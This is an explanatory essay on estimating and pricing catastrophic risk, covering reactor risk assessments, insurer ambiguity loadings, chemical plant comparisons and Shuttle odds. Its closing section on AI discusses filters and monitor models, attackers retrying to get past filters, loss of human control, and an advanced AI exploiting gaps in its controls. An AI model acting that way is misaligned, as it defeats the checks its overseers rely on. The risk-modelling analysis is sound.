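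Ord and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence about how often technical arguments fail. They cite an estimate by Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true error rate is probably higher. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases. Arithmetic slips like these do not fit easily into the NRC's three kinds of uncertainty, but one missing factor in a formula made an estimate of the Price-Anderson subsidy about 400 times too high.

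Long arguments offer more chances for error. One analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven put the chance of creating a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. The safety case was in fact flawed, because it treated the survival of the Earth and stars as evidence that such collisions are safe, even though nobody would have survived to observe the Earth's destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this after the collider had run for five years, and their new estimate was lower, at less than 1 in a trillion. A flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion, so the formula also needs the probability of an accident if the argument is flawed.

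In an extreme example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a later and more powerful machine. No human argument is reliable enough for such a figure to determine a price.

### Are the correction's inputs any better?

The 1% and the 1 in 10,000 are guesses, and other guesses give very different results, as the table shows for a calculated frequency of 1 in 10 million.

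| Chance that the model is wrong | True frequency then 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 times | 2 times | 11 times |
| 1% | 2 times | 11 times | 101 times |
| 10% | 11 times | 101 times | 1,001 times |

The guesses about model error can also affect the price more than the differences between designs do. The published core damage frequencies of the three new designs that Raju discusses differ by a factor of seven. Suppose each assessment has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that the reactor would then be no safer than past commercial reactors, at 1 in 1,900. The corrected frequencies are 1 in 187,000, 1 in 174,000 and 1 in 168,000. An insurer would charge nearly the same for all three, and designers would gain almost nothing from lowering a reactor's calculated frequency.

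Ord and colleagues accept that these inputs are very hard to estimate, and that the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is the hardest. But leaving out the second part of the formula sets it to zero, which is also a guess and the least plausible one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is itself one of the options. That is a good reply for a government, which sets a price of zero if it licenses a plant without a charge, but a private insurer can refuse to sell the policy.

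The same calculation, worked backwards, shows when the published figure is good enough. For the correction to add less than 10% to a frequency of 1 in 10 million, the product of the two guesses must be less than 1 in 100 million. If the model has a 1% chance of being wrong, the true frequency in that case must be below 1 in a million. Anyone who wants to use the published figure as a price would have to defend that claim.

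Critics also object that the true risk could just as well be lower than the estimate. This is a fair point about ordinary estimates, but a calculated frequency of 1 in 10 million can't be much too high. In the example, correcting an overestimate could save at most $2,000 a year, while correcting an underestimate could add thousands of times as much. For operating plants, errors in both directions matter. El-Shanawany says analysts often build in cautious assumptions that later users don't see. In one case, analysts assume that operators have three hours to act, when they would probably have 12 to 18. With a more realistic time, operator error drops from the largest contributor to risk to the second largest.

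Another objection is that almost no action would be allowed under this argument, because nobody can completely rule out a disastrous flaw. Ord and colleagues reply that if an action has no plausible way of causing a disaster, not acting is just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel out for a reactor, because it contains enough radioactive material to do great harm.

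Independent checks can reduce the correction. If two assessments agree and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the corrected frequency in the example falls from 11 times the calculated one to 1.1 times. But assessments can share flaws. If a tenth of the flaws affect both, the corrected frequency is about twice the calculated one. Two teams that use the same failure data and consensus models therefore provide much less reassurance than two that start from different evidence.

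### What insurers charge for ambiguity

Insurers charge extra when they don't trust a probability. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, sent questionnaires to 1,165 North American actuaries and got usable answers from about 40%. The actuaries had to price a warranty on a computer part that would cost $100 to repair. Hogarth and Kunreuther told some actuaries that experts agreed on the probability of a breakdown. They gave others the same probability as a best estimate, but told them that the experts disagreed and that they should not be at all confident in it. They also varied the probability, the number of computers, and whether breakdowns were independent or would affect every computer at once.

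The case in which every computer fails together is the closest to a catastrophe. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, give the median answers for 100,000 computers, from which these prices follow:

| Chance of a breakdown | Expected loss per computer | Price when experts agree | Price when the probability is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $12.50 | $25 |
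| 1% | $1 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.10 | $1 |

Ambiguity doubled the price at a probability of 10% but raised it nine- or tenfold at the lower probabilities. Each of these prices comes from only about 14 to 22 actuaries, and nobody asked them about risks as rare as a reactor accident. Of the six actuaries who refused to insure at all, five had the version with an ambiguous probability and linked breakdowns.

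Standard economic theory predicts no extra charge for ambiguity when an insurer covers a single risk. If one expert puts the chance of a large loss at 10%, another puts it at 30% and the insurer trusts them equally, it faces a 20% chance of that loss, the same as if both had said 20%. With many independent risks, disagreement adds some risk, because losses will be higher across the whole portfolio if the pessimistic expert is right. The actuaries charged more for ambiguity in both situations.

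Most of the actuaries who explained how they set their prices began with the expected loss, and many then raised it without saying why they chose that amount. For a 35% chance of losing $100,000, one actuary charged $35,000 when the probability was known and $43,750 when it was ambiguous, noting only a "conf factor" of 1.25.

Kunreuther and colleagues also surveyed underwriters, who decide whether to sell a policy and at what price. They wrote to 190 randomly chosen insurance companies and got 171 questionnaires back from 43 of them. In the scenarios below, the best estimate was a 1% chance of losing $1 million, so the expected loss was $10,000. Where the loss was uncertain, it could range from zero to $2 million. The premiums exclude expenses and profit.

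| Risk | Probability and loss agreed | Ambiguous probability | Uncertain loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking underground tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |
| Earthquake damage to a factory | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Unnamed risk | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |

An ambiguous probability alone raised prices by 19% to 54%, much less than the actuaries added for a 1% risk that would hit every computer at once. Reinsurers gave similar answers, adding 26% to 69%, but only 9% of those contacted replied. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?* reports an experiment in which American insurers also charged more to cover floods, hurricanes and house fires when the probability was ambiguous. All these prices were hypothetical, so they are better evidence that insurers dislike ambiguity than of how much it would add to a real premium.

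In interviews, reinsurers said they would probably sell a policy at a higher price if experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar, but tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that they were missing something important. They therefore add a loading for model uncertainty, but completeness uncertainty can leave a plant's owner with no insurance.

### Should a charge for imposed risk include this loading?

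A charge meant to reflect the harm a plant may do to others should use the mean and allow for the chance that the model is wrong, because both corrections change the expected damage. The case for including the extra amount that insurers charge for ambiguity is weaker, because most of the reasons for it concern the insurer. Hogarth and Kunreuther mention the cost of bankruptcy and the penalty that managers suffer if their company fails. They also describe the winner's curse, in which the insurer with the lowest estimate gets the business and is likely to have underestimated the risk. A government that sets a compulsory charge does not compete for customers, and its officials do not run a company that an accident could bankrupt.

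Part of the loading could still reflect expected harm. An actuary who hears that experts disagree may reasonably suspect the true probability is higher than the stated best estimate. Li and Wilde (2021), in *Separating the effects of beliefs and attitudes on pricing under ambiguity*, used laboratory experiments to separate such beliefs from dislike of risk and of ambiguity. When ambiguity was high, dislike of ambiguity accounted for the largest part of the price difference. Their subjects priced assets rather than insurance, but the result suggests a regulator should not treat an insurer's whole loading as evidence of greater danger.

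People who live near a plant may dislike ambiguity too. If the charge is meant to measure what they would pay to avoid the risk, it should reflect that dislike, but then the regulator should ask them about it rather than underwriters. A loading could also encourage owners to investigate their plants more thoroughly, since Kunreuther and colleagues expect better risk assessments to lower premiums. But if the loading depended on the published error band, an owner could reduce the loading by narrowing the band, without learning anything about the model's form or omissions.

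Insurers may also count the same doubt several times. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that an underwriter may add a margin without knowing that the actuary has already added one. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each add 50%, the price is 3.4 times the original. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that each state their adjustment openly. Siu and colleagues quote similar advice from the NRC's safety advisers, who want analysts to keep the assessment realistic and leave any added caution to the decision-maker.

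For the reactor with a calculated frequency of 1 in 10 million, the expected damage was $22,000 a year after allowing for possible error in the model. Adding the underwriters' 54% would raise the charge to about $34,000. A government might have good reasons to collect the extra $12,000, but it should present that amount as a margin for caution, separate from its estimate of the harm.

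## How has the method done in chemical plants and spaceflight?

Too few reactors have melted down to show how accurate calculated accident frequencies are, but chemical plants and spaceflight offer two other tests. In Europe, several teams of analysts have separately assessed the same chemical plant, which shows how much the results depend on who does the analysis. Two of the Space Shuttle's 135 flights ended in the loss of the shuttle, which is enough data for a rough check on the odds that NASA quoted.

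### Canvey Island and Rijnmond

Chemical engineers borrowed risk assessment from the nuclear industry in the mid-1970s, after explosions, fires and toxic clouds at large plants. Pasman and Fabiano recall in *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments* that some saw it as a panacea, while others doubted that anyone could quantify human error.

The method had an early public test at Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to oil, gas and chemical works. Two companies had permission to build refineries there. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a handbook on chemical plant safety, one started building in 1972 and stopped the next year for a design review. A public inquiry into whether to revoke the other company's permission led to the risk study. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, gave the study to the reliability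 specialists of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. According to Hansard (1978), the record of the British Parliament, the HSE's report compared the results with everyday risks, as the Reactor Safety Study's summary had done, but also stated how much confidence to place in the figures.

Critics objected to both the method and the size of the calculated risks. The HSE commissioned more work, and its second report, in 1981, used a revised method and gave somewhat lower risks. Anyone who had based a premium on the first report would have had to reduce it, at least partly because of the new method rather than any change in the plants' safety.

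The authorities could act without settling the exact figures. In August 1978, Canvey's member of parliament, Sir Bernard Braine, told the Commons that the report showed existing risks to be unacceptable (Hansard, 1978). By October 1981, the HSE had served three enforcement notices on one of the high-risk sites and begun one prosecution, according to a ministerial answer (Hansard, 1981). Lees (1982) thought it significant that the regulator had done the Canvey assessment, since British industry seemed hesitant to publish such numbers.

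The Dutch counterpart, published in 1982, was a pilot study of six hazardous installations in Rijnmond, the industrial area around Rotterdam. Quantified risk later became a routine part of Dutch licensing and land-use planning. Under the Dutch criteria, a new plant should expose a person living nearby to no more than a 1 in a million chance of death per year.

Both studies also became sources of data. Analysts in a European project that began in 1998 still included the Rijnmond tables and both Canvey reports in their shared list of sources.

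### Several teams, one ammonia plant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the first large comparison from 1988 to 1990, with 11 teams assessing the same ammonia plant. According to CORDIS, the Commission's research database, the Dutch environment ministry was to run SAFETI, a program another participant was also using, so that the organisers could separate differences between teams from differences between methods. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the final results differed greatly, but that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. Pasman and Fabiano call this spread in results an Achilles heel of risk analysis.

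The follow-up project, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and aimed to find those causes. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven experienced teams from six countries assessed a real ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser factory. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams had the same documents, visited the site and could question its staff. To hide the plant's identity, the organisers invented its surroundings and gave it more neighbours than it had.

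Six of the teams calculated frequencies for the same list of accidents. Their estimates differed partly because of misunderstandings. For example, they had assumed different lengths for the same pipe, and some had ignored that parts of the plant ran only some of the time. The organisers corrected these assumptions and asked for new estimates. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after the correction.

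| Accident | First estimates | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Most of the disagreement disappeared for pipes, but estimates for the arm that connects a truck to the plant still ranged from one failure in 480 years to one in 6.7 million years. The team with the highest failure rate had divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or someone connects the arm badly. Published failure rates existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues treat this result as an outlier, and without it the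 remaining estimates differ by a factor of 40. But a driver pulling away too early is a plausible cause of a spill, and leaving it out is also a guess about how often it happens.

Other differences arose because teams used different databases or took different numbers from the same one. In the last row, the spread grew because one team's second estimate was more than 600 times its first.

The teams also disagreed about the harm an accident would do. For the rupture of a ship's tank, they calculated how far away the ammonia would still be concentrated enough to kill 1% of people exposed for half an hour. In calm weather, the answers ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because the teams' estimates of how much spilled ammonia would evaporate from the water ranged from 8% to 60%. The teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently too. For the refrigerated tank, some took it to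 mean that all the ammonia would escape into the air at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would fail. Lauridsen and colleagues rated such differences in definition as the largest source of uncertainty in the final risk.

The teams agreed better on which accidents were more likely. According to Lauridsen and colleagues, all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely, and four ranked an accident involving the ship's unloading arm as the most likely. However, the team that raised its estimate 600-fold moved the truck's tank from last place to fourth of 11 as a result. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would require instead of calculating frequencies, and it took no account of how reliable each safeguard was. It disagreed sharply with the others about two accidents,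 ranking the truck's tank among the most likely and the ship's arm among the least likely.

### Six premiums for the same plant

Suppose an insurer sells the ammonia store a policy that pays $10 million for any of the 11 accidents on the common list, and keeps a quarter of the premium for expenses and profit. The table adds up each team's frequencies under the common assumptions, leaving out the one or two accidents that some teams did not assess.

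| Team | One of the accidents happens | Annual premium |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | once in 98 years | $136,000 |
| 4 | once in 200 years | $67,000 |
| 1 | once in 2,000 years | $6,700 |
| 2 | once in 2,100 years | $6,500 |
| 5 | once in 11,700 years | $1,100 |
| 7 | once in 36,900 years | $360 |

The highest premium is nearly 380 times the lowest. Adding up the accidents does little to average out the disagreement, because one item, the ship's unloading arm, makes up about half of the lowest total and more than half of every other total. Two teams agree closely only because they used the same figure for that arm.

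A loading based on one team's own margin of error would probably be too small, because a single assessment cannot measure the uncertainty that comes from differences between analysts. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which teams gave error ranges significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

The same spread mattered less to a regulator, because every team that calculated the risk to the whole population found that the plant, with its hypothetical neighbours, exceeded the Dutch limit. The limit allows ten deaths in an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, while the teams' estimates at that frequency ranged from 20 to 2,000. If each death led to a $1 million claim and this were the only possible accident, the expected liability would range from $200 to $20,000 a year. A policy limit of $100 million would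 reduce the top of that range to $1,000.

Planners who need a safety distance are in a harder position than this regulator. One team estimated that the area where a permanent resident would face at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying each year had an average radius of 125 metres, while another team estimated 1,310 metres. The larger area was about 110 times the size of the smaller.

### Making the results agree

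Later comparisons found closer agreement. A Dutch exercise, *Benchmark risk analysis models*, applied five sets of tools to an imaginary plant and got results mostly within a factor of ten of one another. The French institute INERIS and its Dutch counterpart also found that their countries' methods, though significantly different, gave quite similar results for an imaginary depot of flammable liquids.

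Since January 2008, Dutch plants have had to use a single program, SAFETI-NL, for risk calculations. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* explains that the Dutch considered comparable results more important than absolutely correct ones. That priority is sensible for treating licence applicants equally, but not for setting a premium. The Dutch method also uses standard failure rates, so a plant with extra safety measures gets the same calculated risk as one without them. A charge based on it would give owners no reason to install them. Britain gets consistency by having the HSE do the assessments itself, and its experts can adjust the standard rates for site conditions.

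Pasman and Fabiano find a compulsory program scientifically unsatisfactory, because it limits the user's influence without making the answer more realistic. They would rather improve the models and test them against experiments. Field trials can test predictions of how a released gas spreads, but they can't measure how often an unloading arm breaks. *Jack Rabbit III*, from the atmospheric dispersion modelling committee ADMLC, reports that between 2021 and 2024, 21 groups submitted 27 sets of predictions of how ammonia had spread in field trials from the 1980s and 1990s. Most models met the usual standards of accuracy, but at a given distance the predictions could range over one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements, and groups that used the same model often got different answers.

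### The Space Shuttle

Before the Challenger accident of January 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. With a launch every day, that would mean one loss in 274 years. NASA's engineers thought the chance was closer to 1 in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, drew attention to the managers' figure, which Big Think calls preposterously low. The managers' confidence left crews with no means of escape after the first test flights, because NASA had concluded that those flights would resolve all the unknowns.

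The managers reached their figure of 1 in 100,000 without a probabilistic risk assessment. NASA had turned away from the method during the Apollo programme and relied on careful design and engineering judgment for the shuttle. It returned to PRA after Challenger, and Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) note that some studies were required before the launch of the Galileo space probe, which carried plutonium. In 2005, two years after a second shuttle, Columbia, was lost, the agency put the risk at 1 in 100 per flight, according to The New York Times' *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (2005).

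Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in the whole programme would have been about 1 in a million. At the engineers' 1 in 100, it was 39%. The record refutes the managers' figure and fits the engineers', but it can't confirm NASA's later assessments, because the analysts knew about both accidents when they made the 2005 estimate. The one loss in the 110 flights after Challenger is also reasonably compatible with any constant risk from about 1 in 30 to 1 in 1,000.

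NASA's safety office later used its current model to estimate the risk of the early shuttle flights. According to the space news site collectSPACE, the office put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. NASA completed the first 24 flights without a loss, which had only a 7% chance of happening at those odds, so either it was lucky or the new estimate is somewhat too high. If a shuttle cost $2 billion to replace, the expected loss on the first flight was $20,000 by the managers' estimate, $20 million by the engineers' and $222 million by the safety office's.

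*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the shuttle's risk fell almost tenfold over 30 years, but in steps. The risk barely changed during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main dangers, and it fell significantly only after events such as the two accidents exposed them. It could also rise when NASA gave up safety margin for better performance. A run of successful flights was therefore poor evidence that the shuttle was getting safer. An insurer that gave a discount for each successful flight would have charged its lowest premium just before the Challenger accident.

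New rockets have the same problem. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that rockets have failed on early flights significantly more often than PRAs predicted, because the assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flights have removed its early faults. Cross and Vesely propose estimating a new rocket's first-flight risk from the record of other rockets' early flights. This method can't be used for a new technology that has no comparable predecessors.

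### What industrial insurers use instead

Underwriters of refineries and chemical works generally start with the estimated maximum loss, which is the most they think a single event could plausibly cost at a site, for instance if the largest likely cloud of escaped gas exploded. They use it to decide how much of the risk to keep and how much to pass on to others. They base the price mainly on claims experience with similar plants, then adjust it up or down after an engineering survey of such things as equipment spacing, fire protection, maintenance and management. Nuclear insurers' rating factors work in much the same way.

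Suppose that insurers pay $150 million a year in claims on chemical plants worth $100 billion. A plant worth $1 billion then starts with an expected annual loss of $1.5 million, which a good survey might reduce by a tenth. If the plant's estimated maximum loss is $600 million and its insurer can afford to lose $50 million, it has to find others to cover the remaining $550 million. Most of the claims used to calculate the $1.5 million would be for fires, breakdowns and smaller explosions, so the underwriter still has to judge how much to add for a disaster that is not in the record.

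Experts disagree about the consequences of an accident as well as its frequency. In ASSURANCE, estimates of how often a pressurised tank would rupture varied by a factor of 33, and estimates of the distance at which the ammonia could kill varied by a factor of seven. If the area at risk grows with the square of the distance, a factor of seven in distance is a factor of more than 40 in area. An estimate of the maximum loss for such a plant, which leaves out frequency, could therefore be as uncertain as an estimate of the frequency.

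Insurers limit their exposure to industrial catastrophes. Radetzki and Radetzki found in 2000 that liability cover for them seldom exceeded $500 million, and that above this the price of extra cover rose far beyond any reasonable estimate of the expected loss. When insurers have no loss statistics, they sometimes use probabilities from physicists and engineers, but they consider these less reliable than loss statistics.

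### Why hurricane models set prices

The same insurers accept much larger losses from natural disasters. Hurricane Andrew cost them $18 billion in 1992, and the Northridge earthquake in California cost them $13 billion in 1994. The largest industrial loss in the list Radetzki and Radetzki use, the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform, cost $2.7 billion. Reinsurers trust computer models to price natural disaster risks, although the models, like a PRA, calculate losses from events that have not happened.

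One reason is that damaging storms are frequent. Radetzki and Radetzki cite estimates of a 2 to 3% yearly chance of a $20 billion natural catastrophe in the United States, compared with 0.3% or less for a nuclear accident of that size in all the industrialised countries together. Even at 3%, such a catastrophe happens only about once in 33 years, so the most extreme part of a hurricane model is also largely untested. But modellers can check the rest against smaller storms. A single hurricane can provide claims data on many thousands of insured houses, while an accident at a chemical plant provides data on one plant. Each hurricane claim shows how much damage a certain wind speed does to a certain type of building.

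Several companies also sell competing models, so a reinsurer can run the same portfolio through two of them and see how far the results differ. ASSURANCE once compared different teams' estimates for an ammonia store, but no later accident showed which team had been closest. A property insurer has a list of the buildings it covers, with their locations, construction and insured values, but the cost of an industrial disaster depends on who is downwind and what courts award years later. Radetzki and Radetzki give this as another reason why insurers prefer natural disasters, which mostly cause property damage that is quick to settle.

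Insurers have still made serious mistakes in pricing natural catastrophes. At least ten American insurers failed after Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake. Radetzki and Radetzki blame the way risk had accumulated. Each additional policy an insurer sold on a house in Florida increased what a single storm could cost it, even though the sale seemed to spread its risks. Andrew could have cost insurers nearly $50 billion if it had taken a more northerly path and hit Miami.

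Models have also left out causes of loss, as plant assessments do. The Northridge earthquake occurred on a fault that geologists had not mapped. When Hurricane Katrina broke the levees of New Orleans in 2005, much of the damage came from flooding that insurers' models had treated poorly or not at all. The earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident was stronger than Japan's official hazard assessment had considered possible on that part of the coast. After losses like these, modellers revised their models, and because most property policies last only a year, insurers could soon charge prices based on the revisions.

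## Can the failure probability of an AI system be calculated this way?

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe that modellers could use to correct their estimates, as hurricane modellers can after a disaster. A calculation built up from smaller failures would therefore be especially useful, and regulators have begun to ask for one. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act tells developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, without defining it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what the phrase should mean. They concentrated on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI, and found that the field has no agreed method.

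A reactor's risk assessment needs a list of events that can start an accident, parts with known failure rates, barriers that fail more or less independently, a plant that changes little, and a model of the harm. AI systems have counterparts for some of these, mostly where the harm is familiar.

### Starting events and parts

Rasmussen's team could argue that its list of initiating events was nearly complete because a large release requires melted fuel, and fuel melts only if it overheats. Nobody has found a similar precondition for harm from a general-purpose AI system, which can do harm by failing at a useful task or by succeeding at a dangerous one. The best list, MITRE ATT&CK, covers cyberattacks. It is a public catalogue of attackers' methods that breaks an attack into steps such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for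 biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Because analysts can model only some scenarios, workshop participants thought that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the risk.

Failure rates for parts are harder to replace. Engineers can draw a diagram of a power grid and combine the failure rates of its transformers and breakers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that a neural network does not divide into parts in this way, despite research into how such networks work inside. The servers and power supplies that run an AI model have known failure rates, but when they break, the model usually stops running.

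Software also fails for different reasons than a pump does. Butler and Finelli point out in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that programs do not wear out. A fault is there from the start and causes an error whenever an input triggers it. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and how people use it, so a rate measured in one setting may be wrong in another.

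### Barriers, copies and attackers

Developers use several barriers to keep an AI model from causing a disaster. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and may have another AI model monitor what it does. If a filter and a monitor each miss 1 in 100 harmful actions and fail independently, 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If the monitor instead misses a tenth of the actions that the filter misses, 1 in 1,000 gets past both. Such overlap is the AI version of common-cause failure, and software engineers have tested how serious it can be.

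Several teams can write the same program separately and let the versions vote, in the hope that a mistake in one will not matter. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this can happen even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. A failure in one version suggests that the input is hard, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. Two AI models trained on much the same text may also fail on the same inputs.

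Assuming that failures are independent can greatly change the calculated probability. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions of a program vote once a second, and each is wrong once in a million votes. If they fail independently, the system fails about once in 90 million hours. Without that assumption, the same figures are consistent with anything from no failures to about one every 90 hours.

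Copies of one AI model offer even less diversity than separately written programs, because they have the same parameters. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $1 million loss from it. The expected total is $1 million a year whether the losses are independent or all come from one flaw. But if they all come from one flaw, an insurer covering all the companies would pay $1 billion in one year out of 1,000, on average, and nothing in the others.

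Attackers are a further problem, because they look for the inputs that cause failure. If each attempt to get past a filter has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, and can then tell others how. The filter's failure probability therefore depends partly on how hard people try to get past it. The Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage because nobody could estimate its probability, but a risk assessment for AI that left out deliberate misuse would omit much of the risk. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an advanced AI system might itself discover and exploit gaps in its controls.

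### A changing system and its consequences

Reactors run for decades, so an assessment of one stays roughly valid between updates. AI developers release new models within months, and a new model's abilities may differ from its predecessor's in ways nobody predicted. Attackers and defenders change their methods too. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models describe one typical attack against a fixed defence, and that the few people who build them will struggle to keep them up to date. Past data also becomes harder to interpret, because as criminals come to use AI routinely, analysts lose the examples of attacks without AI that they need to estimate how much AI adds.

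Analysts can borrow more from existing models when estimating the consequences. Economic models can estimate the damage from a power cut, and epidemiological models can estimate the deaths from an outbreak, whether or not AI caused it. These models need a defined event as input, just as the Reactor Safety Study's weather model needed a release of known size. For some scenarios, such as a lasting loss of human control, nobody can define the event well enough or say where the damage would stop.

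### A risk assessment framework for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the nuclear method to these conditions. Their framework replaces the list of parts with a list of the system's features, and exact probabilities with broad bands. An assessment has six main steps:

1. The assessors choose how detailed the work will be, and record the system's design, intended uses and safeguards.
2. They go through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of risky subjects, its access to tools and data, and the areas of life it could affect. For each entry, they ask what harm would become possible if that feature reached its highest plausible level and the others stayed the same.
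3. They turn the most serious threats into chains of events. As with event trees and fault trees, they work forwards from the feature and backwards from the harm.
4. They assign the harm to one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic.
5. They estimate the probability of each event in the chain, given the events before it, and use these estimates to choose one of nine likelihood bands for the whole scenario.
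6. A spreadsheet converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and reports the highest level for each group of features.

In a simple case, the assessors carry out the fifth step by multiplying the chance that the system has a dangerous capability, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Test results can inform some of these numbers. If people hired to attack the system got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, the assessors can use that rate as partial evidence of how often criminals would succeed. They estimate most of the other numbers by judgment, using reference examples as a guide. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not be perfectly reproducible, and aim only to get the order of magnitude right.

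Even that would leave a wide range for pricing. Eight of the likelihood bands cover probabilities from certainty to one in a trillion, so the top of an average band is about 30 times its bottom. An assessor who picks the right band therefore still leaves the expected loss uncertain by about that factor.

The framework also combines results in a way that is better suited to warning about risks than to setting premiums. It reports the highest risk level in each group, whereas an insurer has to add up the expected losses from all the scenarios. If ten scenarios each have an expected loss of $1 million a year, the insurer needs $10 million a year to cover them. The framework keeps a record of every scenario, but its categories overlap on purpose, so someone who added them up might count the same accident twice. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the framework keeps the highest estimate,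 which is a sensible precaution but raises the premium.

### Putting numbers on a cyberattack

Other researchers have tried to get more exact numbers for a single scenario. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, consider criminals who trick their way into a large American company with carefully targeted emails, install malware and steal data or money. Their model multiplies six factors:

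expected damage per year = criminal groups × attempts per group × chance of getting in × chance that the malware works × chance of reaching the goal × damage per successful attack

The pilot study by Murray and colleagues estimated only the chance that the malware works. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% if the criminals had no AI. The researchers then showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises used to test AI models. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest task and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts had 15 minutes to estimate the chance that the malware would work if that task was the hardest the criminals' AI model could reliably solve.

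The estimates were 30–35% for the AI models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If the other five factors stayed the same, the second range would raise the expected damage by 60% to 160%. But the experts disagreed widely, and only seven of the 20 people invited answered every question. The researchers also discarded two experts' answers because those two had misread the question. The 30–35% estimate is out of date too, because it describes OpenAI's o1 and other models that developers have since replaced.

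*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends this approach to nine types of attack. For each, it estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. It combines these estimates by repeated random draws, as the Reactor Safety Study did. According to Jackson and colleagues, AI increased the risk across the attack types. In some cases it made attackers more capable, and in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part.

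Small errors grow quickly when a model multiplies many factors. If each of the six factors above could be wrong by a factor of three either way, and the errors were independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 15. If all six were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 729.

Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI model is good at hacking in general. If it is, each of three steps in an attack succeeds half the time, and if it isn't, each succeeds 1% of the time. The average chance of success is 5.9% per step, so an analyst who treats the steps as independent gets 1 in 4,900 for the whole attack, when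 the correct answer is 1 in 80.

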